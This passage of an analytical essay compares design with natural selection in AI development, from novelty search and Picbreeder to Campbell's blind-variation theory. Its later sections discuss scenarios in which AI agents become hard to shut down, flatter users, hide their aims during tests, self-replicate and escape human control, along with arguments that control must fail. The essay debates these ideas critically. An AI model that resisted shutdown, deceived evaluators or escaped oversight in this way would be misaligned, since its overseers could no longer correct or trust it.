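Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, goes much further and proposes replacing gradient descent with blind variation in a simulated ecology where units compete for limited energy. Zare argues that a system with no reward leaves nothing to exploit against its makers' intentions. Zare concedes that the energy rule is a designed selection criterion, but says it measures whether a unit can keep going, not whether it serves a human goal. The proposal is theoretical, and the Pong networks are evidence against its main promise, because they exploited a flaw in the opponent's program even though they had no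 reward. Zare could reply that the networks violated nobody's intentions because the environment specified none, but then the method offers little to someone who wanted a good Pong player.

### Keeping many kinds of candidate at once

Novelty search does not select for improvements to a solution it has already found. Lehman and Stanley suggest using it to find rough solutions, then using an objective to refine them. They cite Jean-Baptiste Mouret's replication of the maze experiment, in which rewarding novelty alone found solutions fastest, while rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal found more exact ones.

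Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, describe quality-diversity search, a family of methods that build on this idea. One of them, MAP-Elites, divides the range of possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best candidate in each. A slow hopping robot competes only with other slow hoppers, so a fast runner cannot displace it. The algorithm creates new candidates by mutating the occupants of the cells. A mutant that lands in another cell replaces the occupant if it performs better, so a mediocre hopper can become the ancestor of the best runner.

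Stanley and colleagues report that Cully, Clune and others used MAP-Elites to evolve a large collection of walking gaits for a robot in one run. When the robot was damaged, it could use the collection to adapt quickly. If the researchers had searched only for the fastest gait, they would have had no reason to keep most of the others, because nobody knew in advance which part of the robot would break.

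These methods still look for solutions to a problem that someone has set. Stanley and colleagues say the methods stop producing anything interesting within days, because there are only so many ways to walk or places to go in a maze. In nature, solutions create new problems. Trees were one way of surviving, and once they existed, eating leaves high off the ground became another, which made giraffes possible.

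Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tried to reproduce this effect in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. POET creates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker while it trains walkers to cross them. It can change the kinds of obstacle and their difficulty, and what a walker learns on one course can help with a harder one. The search branches into many courses and solutions instead of working toward one final course. Training a walker directly failed on some of the courses that POET had solved.

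That comparison resembles the hard maze, except that nobody had to design the sequence of lessons. But the comparison covers only courses that POET had already solved, so it doesn't show how often direct training would succeed where POET fails. People also chose the walker and the kinds of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (2020), which describes a later version, says the original still had trouble balancing creativity and optimisation.

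### Images that nobody set out to find

Picbreeder was a website where people bred images. A visitor saw fifteen images, chose one or more as parents and got fifteen altered descendants. Visitors could publish any image, and others could breed from it. A small neural network produced each image by taking the coordinates of each point and returning its shade or colour. Some visitors had goals, but the community as a whole had none.

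One line of descent in Picbreeder produced a convincing skull after 74 generations, from ancestors that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested whether the same software could find the skull again when that was the objective. They used six Picbreeder images as targets and replaced the human visitors with a program that scored each candidate by its resemblance to the target. They ran the search twenty times for each image, for up to 30,000 generations, with 150 candidates per generation instead of Picbreeder's fifteen.

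Fourteen runs matched the simplest image and eleven matched a crescent. Only one run matched an eye, and it took 4,840 generations, whereas a visitor had originally bred the eye in twelve. No run matched the other three targets, a warped pattern, a butterfly and the skull. A full run tested 4.5 million images, while the line that led to the original skull involved about 1,100.

The successful runs also produced needlessly large networks, averaging 26 connections compared with 7 for the original crescent. Lehman and Stanley had seen something similar in the medium maze, where networks bred for closeness to the goal averaged about 67 connections and those bred for novelty averaged about 25. Woolley and Stanley think that a search for resemblance adds structure in small pieces because each piece makes some part of the image look more like the target.

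They argue that a better way of comparing images would not have solved the problem, because the early ancestors of the eye image looked nothing like an eye and a more accurate comparison would have been even more likely to reject them. They also checked that their comparison worked when the search needed few stepping stones. When they supplied the correct wiring for the simplest image and left only the strengths of five connections to evolve, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

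The comparison with Picbreeder is still uneven. The figure of 74 generations counts only the line that reached the skull, not the others that visitors bred. Nobody decided beforehand that a skull would count as a success, whereas a search with a goal has to reach a target set in advance. Woolley and Stanley accept that Picbreeder might never produce the skull again, but argue that it should be judged on how consistently it produces interesting images, such as cars, dolphins and butterflies. They add that nature has never produced exactly the same organism in separate lineages either. Their standard is reasonable for a search meant to produce variety, but it doesn't help a designer who needs a specific image.

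Another objection is that Picbreeder relied on human taste. Woolley and Stanley answer that visitors who arrived wanting a particular image often found the system frustrating, and that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. This shows that the visitors had no special knowledge of the route to a given image, but their judgement may still have mattered, because they could recognise a promising shape without knowing what it would become. Picbreeder is domestication by the biologists' criterion, since people controlled all the reproduction. Its success is evidence against fixed objectives, but it also supports Tyler's expectation that intelligent judges could run a search without a formula.

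### The same picture from two different networks

Woolley and Stanley concluded that making the skull an objective caused the failure. A later experiment complicates that conclusion, because gradient descent reached the same objective easily. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, rewrote the evolved Picbreeder network in the layered form that gradient descent handles well, without changing what it computed. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull. The new skull looked identical to the old one. When they tried this with the original, irregular wiring, gradient descent got stuck.

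So a directed search could reach a target that blind variation had missed, given a suitable network and a finished image to copy. Kumar and colleagues then looked at how each network produced its image. The networks' only inputs were the positions of points, so the researchers could draw every neuron's response as a picture.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons handled features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides became symmetrical only at the final output. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured" because it splits one idea, such as the shape of a cheek, into several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" because things that ought to be separate affect each other. They compare it to badly written software full of copied code.

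The difference showed when Kumar and colleagues changed one weight at a time. In the evolved skull, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In an evolved apple, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. Similar changes to the trained networks mostly produced meaningless distortions. The researchers found the same difference when they used a more conventional type of neuron, and when they changed many weights together in random directions.

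They attribute the contrast to the order of discovery. Symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors long before anything looked like a skull, so later images inherited it. The trained network was optimized directly to reproduce the finished picture, and nothing in that process required it to learn symmetry first. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the more general point that two networks can match in everything an observer sees and still respond differently when someone alters them.

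If this is common, a designer could match what an open search found but still not what it might find next. The evidence is thin, though, because Kumar and colleagues compared networks for only three images, the skull, a butterfly and the apple. They do cite earlier work in which Huizinga and colleagues found that well-organised networks were common on Picbreeder. Picbreeder and gradient descent also differed in several ways at once. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew, its visitors probably liked symmetry, and gradient descent was given only one finished image.

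Kumar and colleagues do not claim that Picbreeder's method is superior. They expect evolutionary algorithms pursuing a single fixed objective to produce the same disorder, and they accept that a less conventional use of gradient descent might avoid it. The bloated networks in Woolley and Stanley's experiment suggest that the objective matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

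It is unclear whether large models have the same fault. Kumar and colleagues note that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but got the total wrong every time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. Its successor, GPT-4, answered both correctly, but its answers alone cannot show whether it acquired one general method of counting or learned enough separate methods to cover the cases that people try.

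### Whether novelty search is design

Tyler could accept nearly all of these results. People wrote novelty search, chose its behaviour measures and decided what would count as solving the maze, so it is one more method his designer can choose. Lehman and Stanley describe it as doing explicitly what natural evolution does passively. A designer with a goal can imitate evolution's lack of one by leaving the goal out of the score and using it only to inspect the results. Sutton's point that nothing is better or worse without a goal applies to that inspection, but the search itself did not need a goal.

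The experiments count more against Tyler's unstated premise that a designer can tell which method suits a problem. Scoring by closeness to the goal seemed sensible for the hard maze but did no better than chance. Novelty seemed an unpromising score, yet it worked until two walls were removed. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better than search with an objective, and they leave the question of when and why it fails to future research.

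A designer who can't tell which method will work can divide the trials between them. If each method had received half the trials in the hard maze, a solution would have taken at most about 84,000 trials instead of about 42,000, far below the 3 million that closeness alone required. The archive of stepping stones can also be small. Lehman and Stanley limited it to the 250 most recent entries, and novelty search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs. But designers can divide trials only among methods they know about, and Lehman and Stanley first described novelty search in 2008, after decades of work on evolutionary algorithms.

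Stanley and colleagues also make a large concession to the other side when they write that evolution is "only one of many possible realizations of open-endedness", by which they mean the capacity to keep inventing without settling. They see no more reason to think that nature is its only possible form than to think that birds are the only possible form of flight. They say that human brains seem to have the same capacity and that a single neural network might have it too.

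With this, they give up any claim that natural selection itself is indispensable, but they still reject the idea that people can get the same inventiveness by fixing a target and measuring progress towards it. Tyler and Yudkowsky don't have to defend that idea, because a designer with good judgement can change targets halfway or keep an odd result that looks promising, as Picbreeder's visitors did. In 2017, though, Stanley and colleagues thought that no evolutionary algorithm had shown even a hint of nature's inventiveness, and that nothing else in machine learning came close.

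## The view that design is itself variation and selection

Tyler, Yudkowsky, Lehman and Stanley all treat design and selection as two processes and ask how far one can replace the other. The psychologist Donald Campbell thought they were the same process. In a 1960 paper he argued that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention, meaning that people produce ideas without knowing which will succeed, test them, and keep the ones that do. He would have called even an informed trial blind. If he is right, design can't replace selection, because designing already consists of varying and selecting.

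Campbell meant this to cover far more than inspiration. Cziko (1995), in *Universal Selection Theory*, quotes his claim that the process is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". Campbell reasoned that going beyond existing knowledge always means going blindly. The philosopher Karl Popper similarly saw science as a process in which researchers propose conjectures, try to refute them, and keep the theories that survive.

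Variation can be blind without being random. Someone who tries ten keys from left to right is working systematically but has no idea which one will open the door. The theory also doesn't depend on an analogy with biology. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, notes that Campbell's paper never cites Darwin, and that Alexander Bain published a similar account of thought in 1855, before Darwin published his theory. Campbell claims that design and natural selection are two different kinds of variation and selection, since nobody chooses in natural selection.

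Cziko admits that the argument from necessity may be true by definition, because "new knowledge" means something nobody knew before. But the claim about all increases in knowledge could be false, for example if people learned by prayer, or by passively absorbing patterns from experience, as many English-speaking philosophers had supposed.

### How blind a trial is

Simonton defended Campbell's theory for decades, and he now says that some of his own changes distorted it, such as equating blind variations with random ones. His later version treats blindness as a matter of degree. It gives each idea three values between 0 and 1:

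- $p$ is the probability that the person comes up with the idea at the outset.
- $u$ is how useful the idea turns out to be.
- $v$ is how much the person already knew about its usefulness.

An idea is blind to the extent that $v$ is low. Simonton defines the creativity $c$ of an idea, and its "sightedness" $s$, as

$$c = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v) \qquad\qquad s = p\,u\,v.$$

An unusual and very useful idea that began as an informed hunch might have $p = 0.1$, $u = 0.9$ and $v = 0.5$, which gives a creativity of about 0.41 and a sightedness of about 0.05. If $p$ and $v$ are both 0.5 and $u$ is 1, creativity and sightedness are both 0.25, so an idea can be partly guided and partly blind.

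Simonton's example is James Watson, who used models to work out how the bases fit together inside DNA. Watson had four combinations to try and knew one would work, so $v$ was about 0.25 for each. He would have searched less blindly if he had used Chargaff's rules, according to which certain bases occur in equal amounts.

These definitions make Campbell's thesis automatically true of creativity, since an idea whose success the person fully foresaw has $v = 1$ and therefore $c = 0$. Simonton acknowledges that the thesis can now look like a tautology, though he thinks the theory still makes predictions that could fail. Applying the thesis to engineering raises a further problem, because a design can be useful without being creative. If an engineer chooses a standard bridge, calculates the loads correctly and builds it, all three values are close to 1, so the bridge scores almost nothing for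 creativity even though it carries traffic. A lot of good design doesn't need new ideas, so the thesis would not cover it even if every new idea needs a blind trial.

### Testing in the world and in the head

Design looks unlike natural selection partly because designers reject most of their bad ideas before building anything. Dennett's *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) explains this by ranking four kinds of creature by how they test possible behaviour. Darwinian creatures inherit their behaviour, and the test is whether they survive. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try several actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards. Popperian creatures try actions in imagination first, so they can reject a bad idea without being killed by it. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools borrowed from their culture, such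 as words and numbers.

Campbell called the knowledge that makes imagined tests possible a vicarious selector. Principia Cybernetica, an online reference work on systems theory, explains the term as retained knowledge that anticipates how the environment would select. For example, a Breton boatbuilder who remembers which hulls sank can reject a similar hull on paper, without losing a crew. If boats with such hulls keep coming home, the builder can drop the rule against them, so selection acts on the tests as well as on the boats.

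This view appeals to Dennett because it explains intelligence without presupposing it. Dennett (1974) argued that a psychologist can't explain intelligence by putting a clever little person at the controls of the nervous system, and he took natural selection as his model for an explanation that avoids this mistake. On the ladder, foresight is a way of running trials with fewer resources, and it depends on knowledge gained from earlier trials.

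Gabora (2013) rejects the theory as a framework for creativity. When an artist makes a series of sketches, as Picasso did for his painting *Guernica*, each sketch changes the standards for judging the next, so the sketches don't form a generation from which the artist selects. Simonton's version allows for trials that come one after another, and he thinks people can rarely compare two imagined alternatives at once. This version still supports the claim that artists try things and keep some of them, but much of the mathematics no longer applies, because formulas for how a type's share of a population grows don't apply to a single sketch. Changing standards alone would be less of a problem, since in nature the success of one type also changes how selection acts on the others.

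### Design methods on one scale

Scholars of technology have applied the same pattern to engineering. Walter Vincenti used Campbell's scheme to describe how aeronautical engineers gained their knowledge, and George Basalla and Joel Mokyr wrote evolutionary accounts of technology in which new devices and techniques descend from older ones. Castle, Stock and Gorochowski's *Engineering is evolution* (2024) places design methods on a common scale by how many variants they test at a time and for how many cycles.

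Several searches described earlier fit on such a scale, along with the standard bridge:

| Search | Variants per cycle | Cycles | Total trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bridge, built from calculations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twenty training runs, copied and altered for twenty rounds | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| The line of Picbreeder images that led to the skull | 15 | 74 | 1,110 |
| One automated search for the same skull | 150 | 30,000 | 4,500,000 |

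The number of trials is a poor guide to what a search achieves. The automated search for the skull used by far the most trials and failed, while the bridge took only one because the engineer could predict the result. Comparing design methods also requires knowing how well the designer can predict which variants will help.

### Gradient descent as selection

If design is variation and selection, training a neural network might be too, as Erden and Faltings (2025) suggest in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*. A large network begins with far more random weights than it needs, which provide a large pool of variation. Gradient descent then strengthens the patterns of weights that reduce the error and weakens the rest.

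The rule for changing a weight shows where this reading runs into trouble. As Erden and Faltings explain in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025), each step replaces a weight $\alpha$ with

$$\alpha_{\text{new}} = \alpha - \gamma \frac{dC}{d\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the network's average error over the training data and $\gamma$ is the learning rate. Suppose a network has one weight, currently 3, and its error is $C = (\alpha - 5)^2$. The slope at 3 is $-4$, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight moves to 3.4, towards the best value of 5. A blind change would go the wrong way half the time. With ten weights, a random guess about whether to raise or lower each one would be right about all ten only once in 1,024 tries, whereas the program calculates all ten directions before it changes anything.

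So a gradient step is not blind to the error. It can still increase the error, because the slope describes only how the error changes near the current weight. With a learning rate of 1.2, the same calculation would move the weight from 3 to 7.8, further from 5 than it started.

Erden and Faltings themselves call the process directed selection and add that training doesn't renew the variation. When engineers train the network on a new task, the new adjustments affect the whole network and can destroy what it learned before. The immune system, by contrast, produces new variants of its cells where and when it needs them. Training also differs from selection in Lewontin's sense because a weight persists and changes but doesn't leave copies that inherit its value.

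Cziko classes this kind of training as instruction rather than selection. He compares it to inserting a blank key into a lock and filing it where the lock leaves marks. The marks show where to cut, so nobody has to try a whole set of finished keys. He thinks the blind part is the choice of starting weights. If training gets stuck at a poor solution, the engineer has to start again from new random weights without knowing which will work better.

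Development is also partly blind at the level of the whole model. The program calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the error, but developers don't know beforehand everything the finished network will be able to do, so they train it, test it, and decide whether to keep it. In Simonton's terms, $v$ can be high for each step and low for the run as a whole. Campbell's theory therefore describes what developers do with trained models much better than it describes how training works.

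### Where good guesses come from

The example of gradient descent leads to the main objection to Campbell, which is that people's proposals are correlated with what will work. Mutations arise regardless of what an organism needs, so calling both mutation and design blind seems to leave out what makes design different. Stein and Lipton (1989), in *Where Guesses Come From*, point out that an astronomer's guesses are usually about things relevant to astronomy, such as asteroids. Similarly, an engineer who proposed alloys and wing shapes without regard to whether they would help would lack most of the skill that people pay for.

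Stein and Lipton, who defend Campbell, first argue that some of the guidance is an illusion. In an example they borrow from Dennett, a swindler predicts a win to half of a long list of gamblers and a loss to the other half, then writes again only to those who received the correct prediction. If he starts with 1,024 names, 32 people will see five correct predictions in a row and may think he can see the future. A scientist's success can mislead in the same way if she has forgotten her failed ideas, never became conscious of them, or invented a justification after a lucky guess.

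Stein and Lipton don't think this explains everything. They say it would be wild to suppose that Kepler found his laws of planetary motion by a single hidden lucky guess. They trace the real guidance in such discoveries to heuristics, which are rules of thumb that restrict what people try. For example, a chemist who wants to explain how a compound behaves first considers explanations that worked for similar compounds. They compare such rules to a half-wing, which cannot fly but may have helped an animal trap insects, and so was available when flight became possible. Some heuristics are innate, but Stein and Lipton argue that people acquired many of the others through earlier trial and error.

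Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, turn this into a general argument. If a process regularly meets some requirement, such as a designer's proposals regularly working, the explanation must be luck, selection, or something that guided the process beforehand. Luck can't explain regular success, and prior guidance must itself be explained by either luck or earlier selection. Heylighen (1991), in *The Principle of Blind Variation*, adds that the alternative is to assume foreknowledge that nothing explains.

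This is a good account of where skill comes from, but it doesn't show that a skilled designer still needs trials. An engineer who looks up the strength of steel in a table doesn't repeat the tests behind the table. Cziko similarly notes that copying a program onto a second computer gives that computer new abilities without any trial and error there, although somebody had to debug the program first. Selection may therefore be unnecessary now for any problem that existing knowledge covers, even if it was once indispensable.

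Campbell would answer that such cases contain nothing new. But knowledge often applies to cases beyond the trials that produced it. Suppose engineers learn a formula by breaking short beams, then use it to design a longer beam than anyone has built. If the result counts as already known, then existing knowledge can yield new designs without blind trials. If it counts as blind because the formula might fail, then "blind" covers both a wild guess and an almost certain prediction. Either way, the claim that designers *must* proceed blindly has little force. *The Organization of Knowledge*, a critique of Campbell by other philosophers, makes the related argument that a theory of selection can't explain how stored knowledge regulates behaviour, because it ignores how the knowledge is organised.

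Campbell's comments on an early AI program show how guidance can both help and limit a search. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020) quotes him on the Logic Theorist, Herbert Simon's theorem-proving program, which kept any step that made a formula more similar to the one it was trying to prove and discarded steps that made it less similar. Campbell called such selectivity "already achieved wisdom". It greatly reduced the search, but it ruled out roundabout proofs that begin by moving away from the target. Lehman and Stanley later used their finger trap example to make the same criticism of objectives.

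The post disputes another writer's view that Campbell counted any fallible heuristic as blind. It interprets Campbell as treating the heuristic itself as guided and only the search among the remaining possibilities as blind. This division of design is more useful because it allows for skill and lets the blind part shrink as designers learn.

### What remains in dispute

How much of the variation must be blind depends on the problem. Cziko contrasts a thief guessing the four-digit code of a stolen bank card with a farmer looking for the best amount of fertiliser. A wrong guess gives the thief no clue about which of the other 9,999 codes is right, so the thief can only keep trying. The farmer learns from each crop whether to use more or less, and needs little blind variation after the first guess. Tyler or Yudkowsky can agree with Campbell's followers that designers test things. Most of their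 disagreements are about how many trials a designer needs, how well anyone can direct them, and who should judge the results.

Cziko's theory applies equally to nature and to a grower selecting for bigger tomatoes, so it can't settle whether a process without a goal finds things that a process with one would miss. Simonton suggests one reason it might. When people daydream or tinker with no expectation of success, nothing filters out ideas that look useless, and occasionally one of them turns out to be highly useful.

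Calling design a form of selection also doesn't settle when the search should end. Simonton expects a person to stop searching once they have a sufficiently creative idea, because it solves the problem. In nature, however, a successful variant becomes part of the environment in which later variants must survive.

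## The view that selection acts on AI developers whether or not they use it

A successful product also changes the conditions its rivals face. Hendrycks gives the example of TikTok, whose competitors copied its short, addictive clips. The format could spread without any of these companies using an evolutionary algorithm.

On this view, selection is a method designers can use, but it also acts on whatever they build. They can copy selection inside a program and stop the program whenever they like, but customers, rivals and physical wear still affect which of their creations last. Tyler's argument that a designer can choose the best search method doesn't apply to this kind of selection, because nobody chose it.

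### How competition could favour selfish systems

Hendrycks expects competition among companies and armed forces to meet Lewontin's conditions without anyone intending it. Different users will want AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, for different jobs. Developers will build new agents by adapting or imitating earlier ones, and will reuse successful architectures and datasets even when they train a model from scratch. Users will adopt some agents and abandon others.

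He calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. Males that spared the cubs would leave fewer descendants, so the killing persists even though no lion intends to spread its genes.

Selection could act on software in a similar way. Suppose a company can easily switch off one of its agents, while another runs so many daily operations that removing it would cause chaos. The company is more likely to keep the second, although nobody asked for a system that is hard to shut down. Hendrycks also imagines some companies replacing the rule "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent with the looser rule has more options, so it should outperform its rivals. Agents can also gain by only seeming useful. In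 training, people reward the answers they believe are right, so a model may do better by confirming their mistakes.

Hendrycks expects people to hand over power gradually. Supervisors will check an agent's work carefully at first, then, after months without an error, drop the checks to save money. Companies that keep checking will fall behind. Careful developers can't solve the problem by making their own agents safe, because less careful developers will still sell theirs.

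His historical evidence is that AI has become harder to understand as it has improved. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models acquired abilities that their developers discovered only after release. Developers gave up some understanding in return for performance, but this history doesn't show that the systems became more selfish.

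Web browsers are a clearer case of users deciding which products survive. Microsoft controlled every version of Internet Explorer, and its monopoly helped promote the browser. People still stopped using it as it fell behind, so controlling the design did not let Microsoft decide whether it survived. Microsoft issued the last version in 2022, and its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Yet this selection mostly gave users faster and more secure browsers, so market selection need not favour harmful traits.

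The traits that selection favours depend on what buyers and regulators penalise. Suppose hasty AI developers have 10 percent of the market and careful ones have the rest. If the ratio of hasty to careful sales grows by 10 percent with each release, the two groups will have equal shares after about 23 releases, or less than six years at one release every three months. Suppose instead that fines and lost trust shrink the ratio by 5 percent with each release. The hasty developers' share then falls to about 3 percent over the same period.

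Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition and so stop natural selection, but in his account no single developer could do this alone.

### Dogs, aircraft and nuclear reactors

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He begins with Lewontin's conditions, which cover any kind of selection, but his prediction that AIs will be selfish relies on what blind selection does in the wild. Dogs meet the same conditions, and people have bred many of them to be meek. Owners kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding, so those dogs leave fewer descendants. Some breeds are vicious because their breeders wanted vicious dogs.

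A biologist could still describe a cocker spaniel's genes as selfish, since they get people to copy them by producing floppy ears and soft fur. Boudry and Friederich accept this as a metaphor but say it adds little, because breeders' preferences already explain those traits. The metaphor also gives no reason to expect the dog itself to be selfish.

Boudry and Friederich argue that people control the reproduction of AI systems, even when a developer runs a genetic algorithm inside a project. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. They expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit. They add that a system domesticated in this way may still be dangerous, since an army could select the most lethal weapons while keeping full control over which ones it builds.

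They then ask whether competition would push developers to neglect safety. Aviation became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power now causes among the fewest deaths per unit of energy of any energy source, even counting accidents and waste, although some critics expected competition to produce cheap, dangerous reactors.

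These cases refute the claim that competition always erodes safety. They are weaker evidence that it will make AI safe, because something in both industries made danger expensive for the seller. Boudry and Friederich credit better engineering and regulation as well as customers' demand for safety. In a popular essay on their paper, Boudry attributes the nuclear record mainly to public fear of radiation, apart from the technology's own merits. Airline passengers also share the danger of a bad aircraft, whereas a company that buys a ruthless negotiating agent may make money while other people suffer the harm, so its purchases would not push developers towards safety.

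Boudry's essay extends the reply to competition between states, arguing that even hostile governments would not want AI systems that turn against their makers. That is a good reason to think nobody will deliberately breed such systems. But the company with the entangled agent did not want one that was hard to remove either, and it kept the agent because removing it was inconvenient.

### Traits that breeders cannot see

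Boudry and Friederich identify two ways AI differs from aircraft and reactors. The first is its range of uses. Safety engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, and can design rules for each. A general AI system could cause harm in too many ways to list in advance. Boudry and Friederich answer that wide use will also bring many kinds of tests, and that people will choose the criteria for each. They accept that regulators may fail to make AI safe, but see no reason that such a failure would favour selfishness.

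The other difference is that engineers understand the mechanisms of an aircraft far better than those of a large neural network. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders before modern genetics also had little understanding of the mechanisms they relied on, and that choosing among systems one doesn't understand is still not blind selection.

However, they also quote Darwin's warning that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A breeder who can't see a trait can't select against it, and may accidentally favour it if it accompanies a desirable one. Boudry adds that domestication is often superficial. After thousands of years of breeding for docility, dogs still sometimes bite, and cattle, sheep and pigs still struggle at slaughter. He would prefer AI systems without even a trace of an instinct for self-preservation. AI systems don't descend from wild animals, but the example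 shows that controlling reproduction for a long time doesn't guarantee control over every trait.

An agent that understood how people were selecting it might behave well during tests to hide its selfish aims, which could make its visible behaviour a particularly poor guide to those aims. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent would do this, but object that the argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without prompting developers to select against the trait. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

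Their reply depends on what "selfish" means. They apply the word to an agent that has its own survival as an unconditional goal, and an agent must have such a goal before it can hide it, whereas Hendrycks applies the word to behaviour, which needs no prior goal. If people reward a model whenever its answers look right, flattery and concealment can spread because they work, as the lions' killing does. His account therefore isn't circular, though the behaviour must still escape correction for long enough to spread.

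### When copying escapes human control

An animal becomes feral when it escapes and chooses its own mates. Boudry and Friederich say an AI system would become feral if it copied itself without human supervision, as computer viruses do. They would expect the dangers that Hendrycks describes if the copies also varied and competed for computing power and money. They can't rule out an accidental release or an experiment by a reckless group.

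Even so, Boudry and Friederich think an escaped AI system would probably plan its own development, in which case selection among feral systems might not be blind. Developers would have lost control either way, so whether selection is blind matters more for predicting selfishness than for judging whether the escape is dangerous.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that success on tasks needed for self-replication rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. The tests, run in controlled conditions, measured abilities a system would need to copy itself. They did not show that any system had spread or kept itself running in the outside world. Feral evolution would also require copies to differ in ways they pass on to their own copies. The results therefore weaken the assumption that AI systems cannot reproduce without help, but provide little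 evidence about whether selection would follow.

### Selection inside a single system

Hendrycks and his critics discuss selection among separate AI systems. Remmelt Ellen (2025), in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control*, argues that selection would continue even if one system took over the world. He says that evolution works through every physical interaction between a machine's parts and their environment, though researchers often treat it as an algorithm running on a computer. A control program works only through the machine's computations, so selection can act on far more effects than the program can track.

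His longer post, *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, applies this to fully autonomous AI, by which he means a system that keeps learning and maintains itself without people. The argument runs as follows:

1. The system contains "code", which for Ellen includes any stable arrangement that can affect the world, such as the structure of a chip as well as software.
2. Hardware wears out, so the system has to keep making new parts.
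3. The code varies from part to part, and some variants have effects that happen to help their hardware last or help the system make more of it.
4. Those variants become more common, whether or not they serve the system's original goals.

A single system is therefore also a population of parts. Ellen says that anyone who denies that selection would occur has to assume that none of the system's quadrillions of variants ever gains the slightest advantage.

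Ellen compares a camera with an eye to explain what selection can do that design does not. A camera can have higher resolution and a better zoom, but it can't heal a scratched lens, clean itself or draw energy from nearby chemicals. Designers improve the functions they have in mind, while selection has tested the eye in every situation its owners' ancestors met. Ellen expects a fully autonomous system to combine both processes and produce image sensors superior to any eye or camera.

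Ellen thinks the danger is that machines and people need different conditions. Silicon production involves temperatures of about 1,400 °C, and hardware can survive conditions that would kill a person. Variants that change the environment to suit hardware would spread, and he thinks this would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for humans. He estimates that it would take at most hundreds of years.

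He argues that safety measures would not last either, because they restrain the system's growth. Parts of the system that escaped the restraint would spread at the expense of parts that remained restrained. He compares the measures to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria.

### Whether correction can keep up

Ellen's first four steps are plausible for the kind of system he describes, but they establish only that some selection would occur. His conclusion requires this selection to overcome everything the system does to correct it.

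Suppose a harmful variant multiplies faster than the parts around it by a proportion $s$ in each round of copying, and inspections remove a proportion $d$ of its copies. While the variant is rare, its numbers change in each round by a factor of

$$(1+s)(1-d).$$

The variant spreads only if this is greater than 1, so $d$ must be less than $s/(1+s)$. Even moderately reliable correction can therefore easily outweigh weak selection. If the variant has an advantage of 3 percent, inspections need to remove only about 2.9 percent of the copies in each round to stop it from spreading. If they remove 10 percent, a thousand copies fall to about 23 after fifty rounds.

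Ellen would answer that selection favours whatever the inspections miss. If inspections cannot detect a variant, $d$ is zero, and a 3 percent advantage multiplies the variant a thousandfold in about 234 rounds. His argument therefore depends on variants that are hard to detect, good at spreading and harmful to people, and that keep their advantage. Yet Ellen himself criticises Yudkowsky for assuming a constant advantage, and points out that a gene variant linked to sickle-cell disease helps people where malaria is common and harms them elsewhere. If a hidden variant's advantage varies in the same way, the variant may disappear before it spreads far.

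Ellen thinks control must fail because a controller has to detect what is happening, model it, simulate the consequences, compare them with what people want, and correct them, and each step leaves something out. But a controller doesn't have to track everything. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary of the argument that he helped edit, contrasts a gas with three bodies orbiting one another. Engineers can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, because the molecules' movements average out. With three orbiting bodies, a tiny measurement error can grow until the prediction is useless. Ellen's conclusion would be much more likely if the effects that matter to human survival behaved like the orbits, but the comparison can't show that they do.

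The fifth of the summary's nine steps is the claim that preserving a superintelligent system's values would take more control than any system could have. The summary is meant only to make the case plausible, and a proof of this step is outside its scope. It also compares harmful variants to cancer cells, which the immune system usually suppresses but sometimes misses, and leaves open whether an AI system would do better or worse than the body.

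In the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one reader asked for a link to the proof and received a request for patience with an unfamiliar argument, but no link. Another reader objected that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, by keeping backups and avoiding tasks at the limit of their abilities. This reader argued that small errors then cancel instead of accumulating, and that a more intelligent system should be better at arranging this.

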